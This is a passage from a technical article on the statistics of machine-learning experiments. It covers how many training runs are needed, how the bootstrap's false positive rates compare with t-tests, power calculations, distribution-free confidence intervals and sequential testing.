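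| Patterson and colleagues | 15 runs | One task |
| Colas and colleagues, 2018 | 20 runs | One task |
| Colas and colleagues, 2019 | 50 runs | One task, scores of several shapes |
| Jordan and colleagues | 50 to 100 runs per task | Eight algorithms ranked together on 14 environments |

Recommendations differ partly because people tolerate different amounts of excess error. Nothing changes abruptly at 20 or 50 runs, and a researcher who accepts an 8% false positive rate can stop at 10.

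The number of runs needed also depends on the shape of the score distribution. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small navigation task where about 5% of runs end with very low scores. About 60% of the time, a sample of ten runs contains no such failure, so it overestimates the average and underestimates the spread. In their example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. Those numbers look optimistic as general advice, because 20 runs still contain no failure 36% of the time and 30 runs 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

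Averaging over many games lowers the minimum number of runs Agarwal and colleagues need. Jordan and colleagues also averaged over tasks, but they ranked eight algorithms at once on a noisier scale.

### Many comparisons at once

If five new methods are each tested against a baseline at the 5% level, and the tests are accurate and independent, there is a 23% chance of at least one false positive when no method differs from the baseline. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the five tests uses a 1% level, or a 99% interval. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, provided that each test's real error rate is 1%.

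With five runs per method, the approximate formula gives the bootstrap's 99% interval for a difference about a 5% chance of excluding zero when the two methods perform equally well, instead of the intended 1%. Five bootstrap tests corrected for multiple comparisons therefore have about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, the same as five uncorrected t-tests. With ten runs per method, the interval excludes zero about 2.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 12%.

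The stricter the level, the further into the tails the interval has to reach, and the larger the bootstrap's error becomes in proportion:

| Comparisons | Level for each test | Runs for the bootstrap's rate to be within a tenth of that level | Runs for a t-test to detect a difference of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 50 | 17 |
| 5 | 1% | about 110 | 26 |
| 112 | 0.045% | about 300 | 41 |

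*Calculated for two separate groups with normal scores on one task. Run counts are per method, and detection means 80% power.*

The last row uses the correction by Jordan and colleagues, who divided the significance level by 112. This puts the ends of an interval at the 0.022% point in each tail of the resampled scores, which ten runs on one task are too few to estimate well. A resample of ten draws only from the lowest five runs 0.1% of the time and only from the lowest four 0.01% of the time. The resamples below the lower 0.022% point therefore mostly repeat the lowest few runs, and the lower end of the interval depends on those few scores.

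Taking more resamples doesn't fix this. Hesterberg's reasoning implies about 1.7 million resamples at this level. That many would locate the 0.022% point of the bootstrap distribution precisely, but the distribution would still be based on only ten scores. For ten normally distributed scores, a 95% percentile interval is about 82% as long as the t interval. At the corrected level, it is at most about 62% as long as the t interval, and it misses the true mean roughly 20 times as often as it should. Averaging over 14 environments makes this problem much smaller.

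Comparing whole learning curves also involves many tests. Colas and colleagues suggest deciding on a rule in advance, such as calling one algorithm better if more than 50 of 100 points along the curves differ significantly. Testing each point at the 2.5% level then limits the rule's false positive rate to 5% (100 × 2.5% / 50), however strongly neighboring points are correlated. With five runs per method, the bootstrap's actual false positive rate at a nominal 2.5% is about 8%, so the bound rises to 16%.

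Making fewer comparisons is often the remedy that takes the least compute. Patterson and colleagues advise testing a new component by adding it to one or two existing algorithms and comparing each with its original version, instead of ranking every variant against every other.

### Detecting a real difference

A test can have the right false positive rate and still find almost nothing. Its power depends on d, the true difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. For two separate groups, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, the number of runs per method is approximately

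n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d².

The 1.96 limits the false positive rate. The 0.84 is the point on the normal curve with 80% of the area below it. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Using the t multiplier adds one or two runs, which brings the requirement to 64 runs for d = 0.5, 17 for d = 1 and 6 for d = 2.

The simulations by Colas and colleagues agree. They give these detection rates for Welch's test with normal scores:

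| Runs per method | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 11.5% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 26.9% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 18.6% | 55.3% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 86.2% | |
| 50 | 69.3% | | |
| 100 | 94.0% | | |

Based on these results, they recommend about 100 runs for d = 0.5, 20 for d = 1 and 5 to 10 for d = 2. The figure of 100 is high because they simulated no sample size between 50 and 100.

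They also estimated that the real difference between SAC and TD3, d = 0.93 for the means, would take 10 to 15 runs to detect. The formula gives about 20, and in the table, 10 runs detect a slightly larger difference only 55% of the time, so 10 seems too few.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the average improvement reported on the website Papers with Code was about two standard deviations of the benchmark's noise. Six runs would be enough to detect a difference that large, but published improvements are probably larger than the real ones, because researchers tend to publish comparisons that came out well. The paper suggests calling an improvement meaningful if the new method beats the old one in at least 75% of paired runs. For independent normal scores with equal spread, that corresponds to d = 0.95, which takes about 19 runs per method to detect.

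Many papers use far fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues describe 3 to 10 runs as prevalent in deep reinforcement learning, and Jordan and colleagues list highly cited papers that use one, three or five. Both descriptions rest on well-known examples, not a systematic count. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of models that describe the shapes of droplets, trains every model with three seeds and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation.

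With three normally distributed scores per method, that rule has a false positive rate of 7%. It detects a true difference of two standard deviations 55% of the time and a difference of three standard deviations 85% of the time. The study's claim that three seeds can establish the absence of a large effect is therefore right only if "large" means about three standard deviations.

An accurate interval may also be too wide to detect much on a suite of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With the median over 26 games, reliably detecting a 25% increase took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% increase took 100. The interquartile mean needed far fewer. Jordan and colleagues estimate that identifying the best of several similar algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of runs per environment.

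Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. If two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 10 pairs instead of 17 separate runs per method.

### Why the bootstrap seems more powerful

In the tables by Colas and colleagues, the bootstrap finds real differences more often than Welch's test, especially with few runs. This could look like a reason to prefer it. With five runs per method and normal scores, the rates are:

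| True difference | Welch's test | Bootstrap test | t-test with its cutoff lowered to 1.75 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (calculated) | about 5% | 12% | 12% |
| d = 0.5 | 8.9% | 20.6% | 21% |
| d = 1 | 26.9% | 46.1% | 46% |
| d = 2 | 77.1% | 91.4% | 91% |

The last column shows that the bootstrap's extra detections come from its lower cutoff, about 1.75 standard errors instead of the t-test's usual 2.31. A t-test with the bootstrap's cutoff has the same power and the same 12% false positive rate. Anyone who wants the extra power can run a t-test at the 12% level and report that level.

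The lower cutoff also makes a significant result weaker evidence that the methods differ. When d = 1, the bootstrap test is about four times as likely to reject as when the methods are equal. The ordinary t-test is nearly six times as likely to reject, and it detects this difference 28.4% of the time.

### Planning from a pilot study

The power formula needs the standard deviation between runs, which researchers usually estimate from a few pilot runs. Colas and colleagues showed that a poor estimate can lead to too few runs. In their example, the true standard deviation is 1, and detecting a difference of 0.9 with 80% power in a one-sided test takes 17 runs per method. If a pilot of five runs per method underestimates both standard deviations by 0.4, the formula gives 7 runs per method.

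The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so estimating the standard deviation as 0.6 when it is really 1 cuts the calculated number of runs by nearly two-thirds. With 7 runs, the real power is about 48%.

An error this large is not rare for one method, since five normal scores give a standard deviation of 0.6 or less 16% of the time when the true value is 1. Averaging the variances of both methods reduces this to about 6%. Even with this averaging, a quarter of pilots of this size lead to a plan with less than about two-thirds of the necessary runs.

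In one comparison of two versions of DDPG, the version with the larger sample standard deviation after five runs had the smaller one after ten, 1,086 against 1,454.

Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and more runs in the main study than the formula gives. But a 20-run pilot is larger than the 17-run study it would be used to plan. Estimating the standard deviation from old baseline runs takes less compute, if the new method is likely to vary about as much as the baseline.

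The number of runs should be chosen to detect the smallest difference that would matter, not the difference observed in the pilot. For methods A and B, the observed difference of 3.6 points is 1.28 times the pooled standard deviation of 2.8. Detecting a true difference of that size would take 11 runs per method. But the observed difference has a standard error of 1.78, so the true difference could easily be half as large, and detecting that would take about 40 runs per method.

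Adding runs after looking at the results raises the false positive rate. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after ten runs per method, doubles the number of runs when the result isn't significant, and tests again at 5%, the false positive rate is about 8%, even with an accurate test. Patterson and colleagues advise adding runs when two intervals overlap. This does little harm if the researcher claims a difference only when the separate intervals don't overlap, because that criterion is much stricter than a 5% test. But it does inflate the false positive rate of a test on the difference itself.

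Published results can also be a poor guide to how many runs to plan. Patterson and colleagues repeated the original SAC paper's comparison with DDPG, using 30 runs instead of five. After they added a phase of random exploration that the paper hadn't mentioned, SAC's average matched the published one, but the band around it was wider. Some widening is expected, because the bands show the lowest and highest runs. For normally distributed scores, the average range is 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30. The results came closest to the published ones when they deliberately kept only the best five of the 30 seeds.

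### When more seeds stop helping

All these numbers assume independent runs. Usually a researcher tunes a method's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) once and then trains with several seeds. Those runs share whatever luck the tuning had. If ρ is the correlation that this sharing creates between runs, the variance of the mean of k runs is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, however many seeds are used, the estimate of the method's average performance can't be more precise than one from ten independent runs, each with its own tuning.

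*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* compared ways of varying randomness between runs on five machine learning tasks, with up to 100 runs. Runs that changed only the initial weights were together at best as precise as two fully independent runs. Runs that changed every source of randomness except the tuning were as precise as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs took 21 hours of computing with shared tuning and 1,070 hours with separate tuning, so varying the data split and the other sources of randomness improves precision with little extra computing.

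When all runs use the same hyperparameters, a bootstrap over seeds can't measure how much the results depend on that choice, just as it can't measure the effect of a shared pretrained model. This matters for a claim about a method in general. If the claim is only about the method with those hyperparameters, runs with different seeds are independent and more of them always help.

### Runs, false positives and detectable differences

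For a single comparison of two methods on one task, the table gives the bootstrap test's false positive rate and the smallest difference that an ordinary t-test detects 80% of the time. The differences are in standard deviations between runs, so a reader has to multiply them by the standard deviation of the scores to get points. For methods A and B, whose standard deviation is about 2.8 points, the smallest difference is 5.7 points with five runs of each method and 2.6 points with 20.

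| Runs per method | False positive rate of the bootstrap test | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.9% | 1.3 |
| 15 | 6.9% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.4% | 0.91 |
| 30 | 5.9% | 0.74 |
| 50 | 5.5% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 5.3% | 0.40 |

*Calculated for independent runs with normal scores and equal spread, at a nominal two-sided 5%.*

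## What can be concluded from three to five runs?

Three to five runs per method can reveal a large difference, but any useful confidence interval for the mean depends on an assumption that can't be checked with so few runs. Assuming only that scores lie between known limits, such as 0 and 100%, is safest, but gives intervals about 50 points wide. Assuming normally distributed scores can give intervals of a few points, which are wrong if the method sometimes fails badly. Without either assumption, researchers can still bound the score of a typical run or report how well the runs agree.

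### No interval works for every distribution

By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, a confidence interval for the mean that guarantees 95% coverage for every distribution has infinite average length, so it isn't useful.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof based on a rare extreme score. Suppose a procedure returns an interval that excludes 50 when all five scores are 0. Now take a method that scores 0 in 99.8% of its runs and 25,000 in the other 0.2%. Its true mean is 50, but 99% of the time all five runs score 0 and the interval misses the mean. To be valid for this method, the interval from five zeros would have to include 50. The same argument works for every other number, so the interval would have to include every number.

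More runs don't help, because the extreme score can always be rarer and larger. With 1,000 runs, a score of 5 million that occurs once in 100,000 runs has the same effect.

The theorem is about the mean. Rare extreme scores barely move the median, so five runs are enough to compute a useful interval for it, assuming only that the runs are independent. The range from the lowest to the highest of n scores excludes the method's true median only if all n runs fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability at most 2^(1−n). The range of five runs is therefore a valid 93.75% confidence interval for the median score, and the range of three runs is a valid 75% interval. For method A in the running example, the five-run interval is 69 to 77. The range of paired differences is likewise a valid interval for the median difference. But the median may not reflect failures that affect fewer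 than half of the runs, so a method that collapses 40% of the time can have the same median as one that never collapses.

### Scores with known limits

An accuracy can't fall below 0 or exceed 100%, so a rare failure can move its mean only slightly. Hoeffding's interval, described earlier, uses only these limits, but it is very wide with five runs. Several narrower intervals make the same assumption. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) proves that one of its intervals is never wider than Anderson's 1969 interval, which is never wider than Hoeffding's at the 95% level. The paper also lists the t interval and the percentile and BCa bootstraps as methods whose coverage falls below the stated level for some distributions.

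An interval based on a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 is sharper still. Nobody could prove that it always worked until Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, showed that Gaffke's test is valid for any number of scores. The interval resembles a bootstrap with random weights and one added score:

1. Add the lowest possible score to the n observed scores.
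2. Average the n + 1 values using random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely.
3. Take the 2.5th percentile of these averages as the lower end of the interval.
4. Start again with the highest possible score in place of the lowest, and take the 97.5th percentile as the upper end.

For pass-or-fail scores, this gives the Clopper-Pearson interval. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared it with other intervals for scores that can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Abraham averaged the widths over 3,321 distributions and recorded the lowest coverage for any of them:

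| 95% interval | Width, n = 5 | Width, n = 10 | Width, n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 97.6% |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 99.1% |
| Anderson | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 99.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 99.1% |
| Student's t | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 6.1% |

The t interval's 6.1% coverage comes from a method that gives the same score in 79 runs out of 80. Five runs of this method have identical scores 94% of the time, and the t interval then has zero width and misses the mean. Most training methods are not like this, but you can't tell whether a particular method is from five identical or nearly identical scores.

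The betting interval tests each candidate mean m with an imaginary gambler. In the simplest version, the gambler starts with one dollar, and each run multiplies the gambler's money by score/m. If the true mean is m or lower, the game is fair or unfavorable, so the chance of ending with 40 dollars or more is at most 1 in 40. The lower end of the interval is the value of m at which the gambler ends with exactly 40 dollars. In practical versions, the gambler stakes only part of the money on each run, so one low score loses less of it.

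Training scores usually lie closer together than 0, 0.5 and 1, but with so few runs Gaffke's interval is wide even when all the scores are the same. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) gives its width in that case as 1 − 0.025^(1/n) for n runs, which is 0.52 for five runs. If method A's scores are percentages, its Gaffke interval runs from about 35% to 87%, compared with 69.2% to 76.8% for the t interval.

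The lower end is so far away because some runs might collapse. A method that scores 73% in 48% of its runs and 0 in the rest has a mean of 35%, but it would show no collapse in five runs 2.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, if five runs all give the same score, any interval with guaranteed 95% coverage for scores between 0 and 100% must be at least 45 points wide, so a better formula can't make the comparison conclusive. For paired differences, which can lie anywhere between −100 and 100, the minimum is 90 points.

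Tighter limits on the possible scores shorten the interval proportionally. If method A could never score below 60% or above 80%, five identical scores would give a Gaffke interval about 10 points wide. But this assumes that even rare failures never score below 60%, and five runs provide little evidence for that.

Guaranteed validity also reduces power. Ming and colleagues used Gaffke's test at a one-sided level of 5% to check whether the mean of scores with no upper limit exceeded 1. When the scores followed an exponential distribution with a true mean of 1.2, the test detected the difference 2.8% of the time with five scores and 51% of the time with 100.

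### Borrowing information about the noise

With a few runs, much of the width of a t interval comes from uncertainty about how much the method's results vary between runs. Results from other methods and tasks may help estimate this variation. If ten methods have three runs each and the same true spread, averaging their sample variances gives an estimate with 20 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 from two methods alone. The t multiplier for comparing any two of them falls from 2.78 to 2.09, and the smallest difference the test detects 80% of the time falls from 3.1 to about 2.4 standard deviations.

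Pooling can't reduce the required difference much further. Even if the spread were known exactly, the true difference would still have to be 2.3 standard deviations with three runs per method, because the two means would still be uncertain.

The gain depends on the methods being equally noisy. If one of the ten has twice the standard deviation of the others, comparing it with any other method at the 5% level gives a false positive about 15% of the time. New methods may well be noisier than their baselines. In the random-reward experiment by Mao and colleagues, two versions of one model varied by very different amounts.

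A hierarchical model is a compromise. It treats each method's variance as a draw from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the methods, and pulls each individual estimate toward the typical value. In a simple version, the adjusted variance is

(d₀ × s₀² + (n − 1) × s²) / (d₀ + n − 1),

where s² is the method's own variance, s₀² is the typical variance, and d₀ measures how similar the methods are. Suppose that three runs of a method have a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical value is 3 points, and d₀ is 4. The adjusted standard deviation is then 2.5 points. This protects against misleadingly short intervals from a few runs that happen to agree, as in *CRAX*.

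A fully Bayesian model also includes a prior for how large the true difference between such methods typically is. Methods A and B differ by 3.6 points, with a standard error of 1.78. If the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate shrinks to 2.0 points and the probability that A is better is about 93%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate is 3.5 points and the probability is about 98%. Both calculations treat the standard error as known. With five runs, the prior visibly affects the result, so a paper should report it.

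Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average if the true values are spread as the prior assumes, but not for every method. In Abraham's comparison, an interval based on a standard prior had 0% coverage in the worst case, which was a method that always gets the lowest possible score. The mean of such a method is at the end of the scale, which the interval never reaches.

### Adding runs in stages

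Researchers often start with three to five runs and add more if the result looks promising but is not significant. Testing twice at the 5% level raises the false positive rate to about 8%, even with an accurate test. With more batches of equal size, the rate reaches 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Someone who keeps adding runs and retesting will eventually get a significant result even if the methods are equal.

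The bootstrap makes this worse. If a researcher uses the bootstrap test after five runs per method and again after ten, the chance of a false positive is roughly 16%.

Group sequential designs, which are standard in clinical trials, fix the testing schedule in advance and use stricter significance levels. With two equal batches of runs and a test after each, one common design uses a 2.9% level both times, and another uses about 0.5% for the first test and 4.8% for the final one. Both keep the total false positive rate at about 5%.

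An exact permutation test on five runs per method can't give a p-value below about 0.8%, so it can stop a study early at the 2.9% level but never at the 0.5% level. If the true difference is one standard deviation and t-tests at the 2.9% level come after 10 and 20 runs per method, the study stops after 10 runs about 46% of the time. It needs about 15 runs per method on average instead of 20, and has slightly less power than a single test after 20.

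These levels work only if the test at each stage is accurate. Bootstrap tests at a nominal 2.9% after five runs and again after ten would still produce a false positive about 12% of the time.

AdaStop, which Timothée Mathieu and colleagues proposed in 2023 for reinforcement learning, applies a group sequential design to permutation tests. It can compare several algorithms at once, and it stops as soon as there are enough runs to separate them while controlling the chance of any false positive.

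A test based on betting lets a researcher check the results after every pair of runs, without a schedule set in advance. Suppose that each pair has a winner, and that equally good methods are equally likely to win it. A gambler bets 50 cents that method A will win every pair and 50 cents that method B will. Each bet doubles with every win and is lost at the first defeat. If the methods are equally good, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, however often the researcher looks. If one method wins the first six pairs, the total is 32 dollars, which is enough to declare a difference, but after five it is only 16.

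This gambler loses everything as soon as each method has won once. A gambler who stakes half of the money each time still has some left after a loss, but needs ten straight wins to reach 20 dollars. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires extra runs, which a study with three to five runs does not have.

A simpler option is to treat the first few runs as exploration and use only new runs in the final test. The first runs can then influence every decision, including whether to continue and which variant to test, without raising the final test's false positive rate.

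### Intervals or significance tests?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and avoiding significance tests. They object to dividing results into significant and not significant. They also object that people often mistake a lack of significance for evidence of no difference, and a significant difference for an important one, even though any trivial difference becomes significant with enough data.

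Intervals are also preferable with few runs because significant results can exaggerate the true difference. With five runs per method, a t-test gives a significant result only if the observed difference is at least 1.46 times the pooled standard deviation of the runs. If the true difference is one standard deviation, significant results will therefore usually exaggerate it. With three runs per method, the minimum is 2.27 standard deviations. A t interval of 0.2 to 6 points at least shows that the true difference may be small, which "p < 0.05" doesn't.

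Intervals also make borderline cases look less dramatic. For methods A and B, the bootstrap interval excludes zero and the t interval includes it, but both range from almost no difference to a large one.

Replacing tests with intervals doesn't solve the bootstrap's problem, because the two are the same calculation. If the interval is too short, it misleads readers about the size of the difference, just as a test with too many false positives misleads them about whether there is one.

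An interval's stated confidence level should therefore match its actual coverage. To get about 95% coverage for the mean over many equally noisy tasks, a percentile interval needs a nominal level of 98.4% with three runs per task and 97.2% with five. With three paired runs on a single task, no nominal level is high enough to give 95% coverage.

### Reporting agreement among runs

One can also use the bootstrap only to describe the runs at hand. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, where they used four seeds to test whether adding artificial training images improved a small object detector that recognizes waste in photographs. Four paired differences allow only 4⁴ = 256 ordered resamples, so they computed all of them. They describe an interval that excludes zero as agreement across these runs, not as statistical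 significance, and point out that a sign test on four pairs can't reach p < 0.05.

This is an accurate description, but such agreement is common by chance. For four pairs and two equally good methods, the approximate false positive rate is 19%. Converting the study's intervals to approximate t intervals, which are about 1.9 times as long for four pairs, shows which results depend on the bootstrap's short intervals:

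| Comparison | Difference in score | Bootstrap interval | Approximate t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All artificial images added vs. real photographs only | −0.204 | −0.251 to −0.131 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
| Isolated objects vs. replaced backgrounds | +0.120 | 0.057 to 0.189 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Some artificial images (25%) vs. real photographs only | −0.059 | −0.114 to −0.020 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| Isolated objects plus replaced backgrounds vs. isolated objects | −0.060 | −0.146 to −0.009 | −0.19 to 0.07 |

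*Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.*

All four bootstrap intervals exclude zero, but only the largest difference is clearly distinguishable from zero after the conversion. Four seeds were enough to show that adding the full set of artificial images made the detector much worse, but not to establish the smaller effects.

Agreement among seeds also can't reveal a mistake that affects every seed. In the study's first test on images with a pasted-in hand, the interval for the improvement was 0.007 to 0.183. Behbahani and colleagues then found that two of the six hand cutouts came from test photographs. After they rebuilt the images from training photographs and retrained the models, the interval was −0.063 to 0.199. Leakage may not explain the whole change, because the new set had only three different cutouts and the four seeds varied widely.

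Small effects need far more than three to five seeds. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, a 100-seed study of bagging, reports results for three individual seeds and the average over all 100 in six comparisons. In three of the six, the three-seed average has the opposite sign from the 100-seed average. For one measure of stability, the differences on the three seeds were −0.065, −0.084 and +0.008, an average of about −0.05, while the 100-seed average was +0.004.

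The study's most prominent reversal is weaker than it sounds, because its three seeds together give an average close to the full result. On the Boston housing data, the new resampling method increased the error by 0.21 on average over 100 seeds (p = 0.0005). The error fell slightly with seeds 1 and 50, which the study presents as a misleading pattern, but it rose by 0.75 with seed 25, so the average change over the three seeds is +0.17.

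Such reversals are expected with an effect this small. The average increase on the Boston data was only about a third of the standard deviation of the differences between seeds. With an effect of that size and normally distributed differences, one seed would show the wrong sign 37% of the time, and the average of three seeds 28% of the time. Detecting the effect with 80% power would take about 70 paired seeds. If the true difference were a full standard deviation, the average of three seeds would have the wrong sign only 4% of the time, and the average of five only 1%.

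In all six printed comparisons, the direction of the effect varied across the three seeds. The three-seed bootstrap interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest, so it would have included zero every time. A researcher who reported the three differences and claimed a direction only when all three had the same sign would have made no such claim in these comparisons.
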